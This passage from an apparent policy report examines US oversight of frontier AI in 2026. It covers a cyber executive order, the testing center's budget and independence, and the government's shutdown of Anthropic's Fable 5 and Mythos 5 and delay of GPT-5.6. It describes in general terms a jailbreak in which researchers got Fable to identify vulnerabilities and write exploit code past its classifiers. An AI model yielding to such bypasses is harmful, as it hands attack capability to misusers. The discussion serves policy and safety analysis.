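Its firm requirements apply to the government. Trump gave the agencies in charge of military, national security and civilian networks 30 days to prioritize their cyber defenses. The Treasury also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could voluntarily coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches.

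Section 3 deals with frontier models. Trump gave three bodies 60 days to set up the arrangements: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They work as follows:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks, and decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting other officials.
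2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that allowed two days would still be within the terms. Coverage also depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but dangerous because of its knowledge of biological viruses would not be covered. The agencies look at what a model can do and do not assess whether its developer has a good safety protocol.

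In the order, Trump told the three bodies to consult the secretary of commerce, through the director of NIST. The order does not mention the US center, which holds the testing agreements, so the center is not in charge of the new tests.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. An agency therefore cannot use section 3 as its authority for such a requirement, though Congress could still create one by statute, which would override the order. The clause clearly applies to release licensing and probably to protocol approval as well, since an agency that let companies develop models only under an approved protocol would in effect be issuing permits.

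Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes how much machinery it creates, including the classified benchmarks and the review window before release. Congress could therefore build on this machinery if it later wanted to make review compulsory. The Congressional Research Service is more doubtful about how well the voluntary version will work, warning of gaps if major developers decline to take part, agencies define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order does not define a covered model and relies on existing agency funding.

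### Staff, assessments and money

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before release. AISI had tested more than 30 models by late 2025, but a count of models isn't directly comparable to a count of evaluations, and neither shows which institute tested more thoroughly.

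The center has a small staff, but Transformer reports that many people think it has some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and is now the center's head of AI safety. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, a $15 million budget would pay for 42 people and a $10 million budget for 28, with almost nothing left for computing.

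Published comparisons of the center's budget with Britain's disagree because they treat a temporary loan differently. In July, Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times the center's. In November, ABC News put the center's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Congress gives the center $10 million a year. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) records that in July 2024 a federal fund for improving agencies' technology lent the center another $10 million. The loan was spread over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. Transformer included half of it and got $15 million for the year, while ABC News counted only the $10 million from Congress. The two comparisons imply roughly the same British budget, since almost six times $15 million is a little under $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million.

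The lower figure better reflects the center's present position, because the loan period ended with the 2026 fiscal year on September 30. In FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, Representative Haley Stevens had already called the money a one-time grant and argued that AI safety needed consistent funding from Congress. She and Representative Jay Obernolte had asked for an extra $10 million in the previous budget round but did not get it.

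The Institute for Progress estimates that the center would need $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million for all its tasks under the Action Plan. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million. An earlier memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposed a much larger center with its own high-security computing, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

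The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. This comparison seems a little unfair, since testing a model doesn't cost ten times as much in a country with a government ten times as large. A more serious problem is that the $84 million covers testing, standards, monitoring and advice, but not the review of developers' protocols, which an approver would have to pay for as well.

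### The argument over voluntary testing

Sexton wants Congress to replace the voluntary system with mandatory vetting that would keep any model that failed its review off the market. He argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Cars only partly support his argument, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and the government mostly checks afterward. Still, those standards are binding, and frontier AI developers face no binding standards at the federal level.

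Sexton's better argument is that the government already blocks models when it wants to, without a predictable process. A jailbreak reported by another company led to the order against Fable 5, and he doubts that officials would have treated a similar report about an OpenAI model the same way. He proposes licensing releases rather than approving protocols, with either the center or licensed private auditors doing the vetting. In both cases, he wants the center to have at least $100 million a year.

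Sexton acknowledges that giving the government power over releases has drawbacks. Developers release models every few months, while a regulator such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to approve a product. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia had begun to use it. He also worries that this administration or a later one could use the power to punish companies for reasons other than safety.

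The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts the voluntary approach but criticizes how the order divides the work. The director of the NSA helps set the threshold for a covered model and also decides in secret which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The Federation proposes that independent, government-funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centers do not depend on developers for funding, and many already hold defense contracts and have secure facilities. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none.

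The objection would also apply to an agency that approves protocols. If an agency writes its own standard in secret and then applies it, its mistakes are hard to correct, even if it has great expertise. Braithwaite's scheme partly avoids this because the legislature sets the minimum and the regulator works above that minimum.

There is still a good case for keeping a small voluntary tester. Governments need to know what new models can do even when they don't intend to block them, and the Institute for Progress points out that CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release. Companies may also be more willing to hand over a model without safeguards to people who can't use the results against them. If a bad result could stop a release, their lawyers would probably want a say in what the testers saw. Politicians would also have less power to misuse if the tester had no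 veto.

The center has supporters beyond those who want more regulation. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, urges Congress to authorize the center, increase its funding and guard its mission "against political turnover".

These are reasons to have a voluntary tester, but they don't show that voluntary testing is enough. Voluntary testing works worst with a developer that has something to hide, which is the developer the public would most want the center to examine. The government could also keep the center as it is and give another body the power of approval.

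### The center against the five requirements

1. A standard to judge by: mostly missing. The center is still working out how to test, and in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* it wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces another draft, on measuring how much a model adds to what people can do, and comments on it are open until February 22, 2027. Guidance from October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), comes closer to the content of a safety protocol. It has ten voluntary practices for cases where an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, such as securing the monitors, shutting the activity down and notifying the government. A reviewer could use them as a checklist, but they don't settle how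 much risk is too much.
2. Expertise: good, but thin. The center's staff could probably find the weak step in a developer's argument. Whether about 30 people could do so for at least five companies, each of which may revise its protocol several times a year, while also testing models and writing standards, is much more doubtful.
3. Access: good for models, unknown for everything else. Testing without safeguards is valuable, and the option of classified work is something a private auditor would struggle to match. But all of it depends on the developer's consent, and nothing that NIST has published shows a right to see training records, internal warnings or incident reports.
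4. Legal power: none. The center cannot demand a protocol, reject one or penalize a breach.
5. Independence: weak. The center does not live on fees from developers, which is an advantage over a private auditor. But it sits in a department whose main mission is economic growth, and its tasks can change whenever the secretary's priorities do. It is also moving closer to the president's staff. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned in October to transfer three of the center's senior officials there.

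## The Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 decisions of 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and then delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. No law had given the government the job of approving AI releases. The US center tested models from both companies, but other officials made these decisions.

### How the order came about

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding unknown software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic released the first one in April only to selected organizations, so that they could fix their systems before attackers found the same flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how this arrangement damaged trust. The administration approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was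 a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before the next models came out.

Those models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, appeared on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners, while Fable 5 has much stronger ones and went to the public. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the US government, AISI and private testers had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

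The two sides disagree about whether the government had cleared the release. Anthropic says it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made the weaker claim that officials knew the release date and did not object. Under a licensing system, a document would show whether the government had approved the release.

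On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned on a call with White House officials about another matter that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

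Around 1 p.m. on June 12, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government license before any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick confirmed on a call that night that taking the models offline was the goal.

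Little more than a day had passed since Jassy's call. A government can halt a frontier model quickly, at least when the developer is within its jurisdiction and obeys.

### What the jailbreak showed

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

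Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and concluded that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Other cybersecurity experts told the administration in an open letter that leading models from other companies had the same problem. The government has published no evidence to the contrary.

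The administration's concerns went beyond this one exploit. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Officials told FOX Business that the workaround had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, which Anthropic denies (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). A source close to Anthropic says the company never refused to fix anything and that officials gave it no details in their first call.

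The government could easily have defended a pause of a few days, even if the reported flaw later turned out to be harmless. Officials who learn that the safeguards on a powerful hacking tool have a flaw cannot know by the next day how serious it is. If it is serious, they can't undo the attacks that people carry out while experts investigate. Eighteen days of controls are much harder to defend this way, since other models could reproduce the demonstration and Anthropic had said so on the first day.

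Some of the officials' complaints also had little to do with the model. They thought Anthropic had been dismissive. One source familiar with their thinking told Axios that, if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A developer could not write a safety protocol to meet that requirement.

### From shutdown to restoration

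Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by June 14, but by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can currently provide.

Anthropic was able to provide a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company's first changes did not satisfy the US center and the NSA, and Anthropic had to make more.

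Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which exempted a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees from needing a license for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained restricted. So the government let the version with weaker safeguards return first, presumably because it knew who would use it. On June 30 Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

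### How an export-control letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sending sensitive technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually sets these requirements through public rules that apply to every exporter. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular item. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that the chipmaker Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about exports to China. For chips, BIS often uses the letters as a stopgap before it issues a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

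Such a letter takes effect immediately, and a company that ignores it risks civil and criminal penalties. It can also apply to people inside the United States, because the "deemed exports" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as exporting it to that person's home country. Because of this rule, a restriction on exports led to a worldwide shutdown.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. A section of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

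These export rules are concerned with who might get the technology, so safeguards matter only if they affect who gets it. The rules are a poor fit for a model that could help an American terrorist make a pathogen, or one that had learned to deceive the people overseeing it, because either could do enormous harm without any foreigner gaining access to it. Even with Fable, the letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve American citizens and lawful residents, and a developer that could verify its users' status could presumably have continued to serve them.

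It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Congress is considering a bill to let BIS control remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, adds that a user who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code.

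The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which someone asks a model a vast number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. If that works well enough, access gives away some of the technology. But according to the Harvard essay, the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs, even though engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

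Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The legal doubts made little difference in the short run because Anthropic had complied within five hours. They would matter more to a permanent approver, since a developer facing months of delay has good reason to sue.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

A request from officials was enough to get OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The company had been showing the model to the government for about a month when two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

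OpenAI complied, and on June 26 it gave the model to about 20 companies, each of which the government had approved. It had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would vet every customer (Axios, in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept useful tools from defenders and other customers. OpenAI accepted the process because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release.

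The US center then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced that it would release the model to the public on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official denied this in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted". The official cited the June executive order and said that release decisions were entirely up to the companies.

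The request was voluntary only in a narrow sense. OpenAI received it less than two weeks after the government had shut down its main rival's best models. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of BIS, warned that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that departed from the order's voluntary path, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Who decided, and how much the center's tests counted

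Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, but he called Amodei at the president's direction. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* names the other officials involved beforehand, including Kessler, Bessent, the national cyber director and three White House staff members. It does not name Chris Fall, the head of the US center. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities and that the center seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, apparently with little effect on the decision.

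Kessler gave Congress a different impression, saying the order was based on the government's "evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he cited the center but did not say what it had found. The order also had no formal interagency review. An ordinary license application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but Kessler said that BIS doesn't necessarily consult them in the same way on an "is informed" letter.

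The center seems to have had more influence over how to bring the models back. Fall led technical meetings with Anthropic from June 15, and if the official's account to Axios is right, the center's dissatisfaction with the first fixes helped prolong the shutdown. But the heads of several agencies had to agree before the models could return, and Transformer reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were pressing Commerce to restore access.

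Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the center thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the shutdown. That does not quite contradict the official's account, since strong safeguards may still be too weak for an exceptionally dangerous model, and the center may have been judging different versions. The center's model assessments might settle the matter, but in June the administration stopped the center from publishing them, according to Transformer.

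### How far this was from approving a protocol

An approver would need a published standard, and there was none. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Developers could tell from this when to expect a review, but not how to pass it. Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler presented the restrictions to Congress as progress toward objective, government-wide standards. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent in August, Senator Gillibrand's office was still asking the administration what its standards were.

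Anthropic has since proposed part of one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first, because weaker models could do the same thing. A scale like this would help officials decide how urgently to act on a jailbreak, but not whether a developer's whole protocol was good enough.

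There was also no written submission of the kind an approver would examine. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and the two sides settled the matter through calls and meetings. The talks concerned one model's safeguards. Lutnick came closest to addressing Anthropic's wider protocol in his June 26 letter, where he wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He did not explain the phrase.

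OpenAI's safety framework counted for little in the decision on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had concluded that the model did not reach its own critical threshold for cyberattack ability, but the White House restricted the release. It did not say whether it thought the threshold was set at the wrong level, OpenAI's tests had missed something, or the safeguards were weak. An approver would have to give its reason, because the developer would need to fix a different part of its protocol in each case.

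The government gave little public explanation for its decisions throughout the episode. Lutnick's first letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the security concern. Sexton complains that the administration also did not explain why it lifted the controls or what had made the model safe. Anthropic published an account of its new classifier, but the company is the public's only source for what the government thought of it.

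Anthropic also had no obvious way to appeal. It could apply for a license, sue or negotiate, and it chose to negotiate. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter that Representative Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who could restore access, by what criteria and on what timeline. A developer would normally learn these things from the law. Even after the partial return of Mythos 5, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time".

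The government could have good reason to treat Fable differently from GPT-5.5, and its argument is better than its critics usually allow. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though, as the critics point out, it could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. But the official who spoke to Axios said that other models did not pass the bar Mythos had set. A small flaw in the safeguards of a very capable model is more worrying than the same flaw in a weaker one, because the next jailbreak might expose much more.

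It does not as easily explain why the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with the earlier Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws. Yet OpenAI received a request and went ahead with a limited launch, while Anthropic received a legal order and had to shut down access. Timing may explain some of the difference, since Fable was already in public use when officials became alarmed. But Anthropic had also been in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell how much that mattered.

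Critics disagree about the remedy. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to giving the government a "kill-switch" to use whenever someone finds a vulnerability. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls push customers toward foreign alternatives. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) complains that the government has no trusted way to evaluate models and no proportionate response when it finds a problem. In Fable's case, a regulator could have ordered Anthropic to block the reported technique within a week and kept a shutdown in reserve.

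On the night it took the models down, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After the controls ended, it promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them. That would give an approver much of the access it needs, but only as long as Anthropic chooses to provide it.

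## White House control of the US center and the independence of an approver

Between April and October 2026, the US center lost two directors, officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, and the White House began to take over its management. The administration could do all this without Congress because no statute establishes the center or specifies who may direct it. An approver without a statutory basis would be just as exposed to White House control, and people would have far more to gain by influencing its decisions.

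### Two directors in four months

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center. He was out within four days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that the White House acted when it realized Burns had worked at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall instead.

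Fall was a reasonable choice because he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration. But he resigned on July 20, less than three weeks after Fable 5 returned to the public, and the Commerce Department gave no reason (Quartz, 2026). A Commerce official said in Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In April, however, a department spokesman had introduced Fall to Mitchell as the center's "next Director" and had not called the job temporary.

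Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on June 30, took over as acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still had not done so in November.

Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary in August that the White House had reportedly ousted both Burns and Fall. That seems right about Burns, but the only public evidence about Fall is his short tenure and some awkward timing.

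The Burns case is more troubling for an approver. If a director can lose the job in four days over a former employer, the next director has a reason to consider whether the president likes a company before ruling on its protocols.

### The pause in public reports

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the president's June executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the story, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. Three days later the government shut down Fable 5. The public therefore lost access to the center's findings just before a decision they could have helped explain.

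Officials worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report on what a model can do might help them. That concern justifies withholding some details, but it doesn't obviously justify stopping the whole series of reports.

The pause also had critics in the president's own party. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, points out that the center's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also notes that the June order lets the NSA director decide when the government may share its new classified assessments with developers and researchers. Together, the pause and the order gave the NSA a great deal of control over what anyone outside government could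 learn.

The center still published some work. NIST issued guidance and, in July, published the joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but that assessment gave Americans no information about their own companies. Khanna complains that even the work on Chinese models had become narrower, because the center no longer published results on propaganda and censorship, a subject it was supposed to study under the president's AI Action Plan.

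### Under White House management

The three officials the administration planned to move to the White House were to report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to an article in The Information that Reuters relayed on October 12. A Commerce official said Secretary Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns left.

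Their two offices also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. So the officials who decide whether to pressure a developer would also supervise the people whose tests are supposed to inform that decision. If the results didn't suit those officials, outsiders might not hear about them.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to a November 8 article that ABC News carried. Critics told the AP they feared that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. The article doesn't describe a case where this happened, but the center publishes so little that outsiders have no good way to find out.

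The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes an executive order rebranding AI across federal agencies. This is presumably why the center became CAISSI, its second new name in about 16 months. The new name does no harm by itself, but the president could change the center's tasks just as easily.

### The September accord and its auditors

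While the center was losing its public role, the White House made a separate agreement with the industry. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on September 29. Microsoft, which lets the center test its models, is not among the six.

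In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described an arrangement in which each company reviews its own risks, outside auditors and evaluators check the work, and the board independently reads the auditors' reports. ABC News quotes Trump as calling this "tremendous self-policing".

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is a vice chair. It started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

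The accord had no dates until December 3, when the Force met the companies and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
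| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the steps is also odd, because the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards do. Until then, they can check a company against its existing framework or work without a specific standard.

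This is still an improvement. Before the accord, the companies faced no common expectation in the United States that they would hire an auditor, and a board may have trouble ignoring an auditor who finds something alarming. But the company hires the auditor, who checks its compliance with standards it wrote itself. In Braithwaite's scheme, a regulator could also reject the rules and prosecute breaches, but the accord includes neither power.

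Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is weighing whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. If it did, the Force would be the obvious candidate for approver, but it would be poorly suited to the role because its chair and vice chairs are political appointees with other jobs, and the government's specialists in testing frontier models work at the center and the security agencies. The Force could consult those specialists, but people who owe their positions to the president would still make the final judgment.

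### The argument for keeping the tester close

Some people argue that the center could gain prominence and perhaps more funding from its move toward the White House, according to ABC News.

The June decisions support this argument. The center had capable staff and a formal home in a suitable agency, but the people the president listens to decided what happened to Fable. An institute's independence does the public little good if nobody consults it. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made.

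Another argument for White House control is democratic accountability. Voters can punish a president for approving a dangerous protocol or blocking a useful product, but they have little power over a technical board whose members they have never heard of. White House control could also allow a faster response if a model starts causing serious harm outside working hours, when somebody has to act before a commission can assemble a quorum.

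The benefits have been slow to arrive. In November the center had neither more money from Congress nor a permanent director. The accountability argument also depends on voters knowing who decided what, which is hard when the reporting line is informal and few findings are published. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

A tester can have influence with the president without the president controlling its findings. The center's staff could brief the White House every morning and still have a legal right to publish their conclusions unedited. The same goes for an approver. The president could keep an emergency power to halt a model, and answer publicly for its use, while someone else decided whether a developer's protocol met the standard.

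### What a statute could protect

Congress could start by writing the center into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which came out of committee in the summer, would do this and raise the center's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. Transformer argues that a statute would at least make the center harder for a hostile administration to abolish and might help it attract talent.

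Codification is worth having, but it mainly protects an agency's existence. In 2026, a law that only described the center's current work would not have kept Burns in his job. It would not have stopped the pause in publication unless it required publication, and the White House could still have supervised the staff.

A fixed term for the director does not prevent early dismissal unless the law also limits removal. Without that limit, it only sets when the post will fall vacant if the president does nothing. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, and Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his.

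Moving the center to another department would change its conflicts of interest without removing them. Lawmakers have discussed the departments of Energy, War and State as alternatives to Commerce, which focuses on economic growth. Energy has national security expertise and supercomputers, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Department of War is in a dispute with Anthropic, which it has declared a supply chain risk, so its rulings on Anthropic's protocol would have little credibility. The president can also dismiss any of the three secretaries.

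The traditional American remedy is an independent commission, with several members from both parties serving staggered terms. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president remove FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Later Courts narrowed this precedent, and *Seila Law* (2020) held that Congress could not give the same protection to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an agency with substantial executive power. That ruling would almost certainly cover a single AI regulator who could reject protocols and punish breaches.

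*Trump v. Slaughter* put the independence of the commissions in question. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in March 2025 without alleging any of the permitted causes. His administration asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, and the justices let the dismissal take effect while they considered the case. Under the administration's argument, members of a commission that makes and enforces rules have no protection from removal. In an earlier order, the Court had treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because of its history and structure, but a new AI commission could hardly claim the same history.

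So anyone designing an approver should choose a structure that would still work if the president could remove every commissioner. Ferguson's seat on the Super Intelligence Force suggests what could happen otherwise, since the head of the agency at issue in *Humphrey's Executor* now helps to run a White House task force. A commission would still have some advantages without removal protection. Several members have to agree, a minority can publish a dissent, and dismissing three people attracts more attention than instructing one.

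A duty to publish reasons is probably the best of these remedies, because it doesn't depend on who the director is. The law could prevent an approval or refusal from taking effect until the approver publishes the standard it applied, the evidence it relied on and the step in the developer's argument that it accepted or rejected. A president could still install a pliable director, but that director would have to publish an explanation that experts could criticize and a court could review. A developer that suspected favoritism could compare its refusal with a rival's approval, which Anthropic could not do in June.

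In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to release its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules. The main difficulty with more openness is that an approver can't publish instructions for a jailbreak that still works, or classified evidence about a weapon. It could publish its decision and the general reason immediately, give the classified part to congressional committees, and release technical details after the developer has fixed the flaw. The exception for sensitive material would need firm limits, or officials would use it to withhold anything embarrassing.

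### An industry-funded regulator

Placing an approver outside the government could also make it more independent of the president. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Its predecessor was the dealers' association whose inspection record Braithwaite admired.

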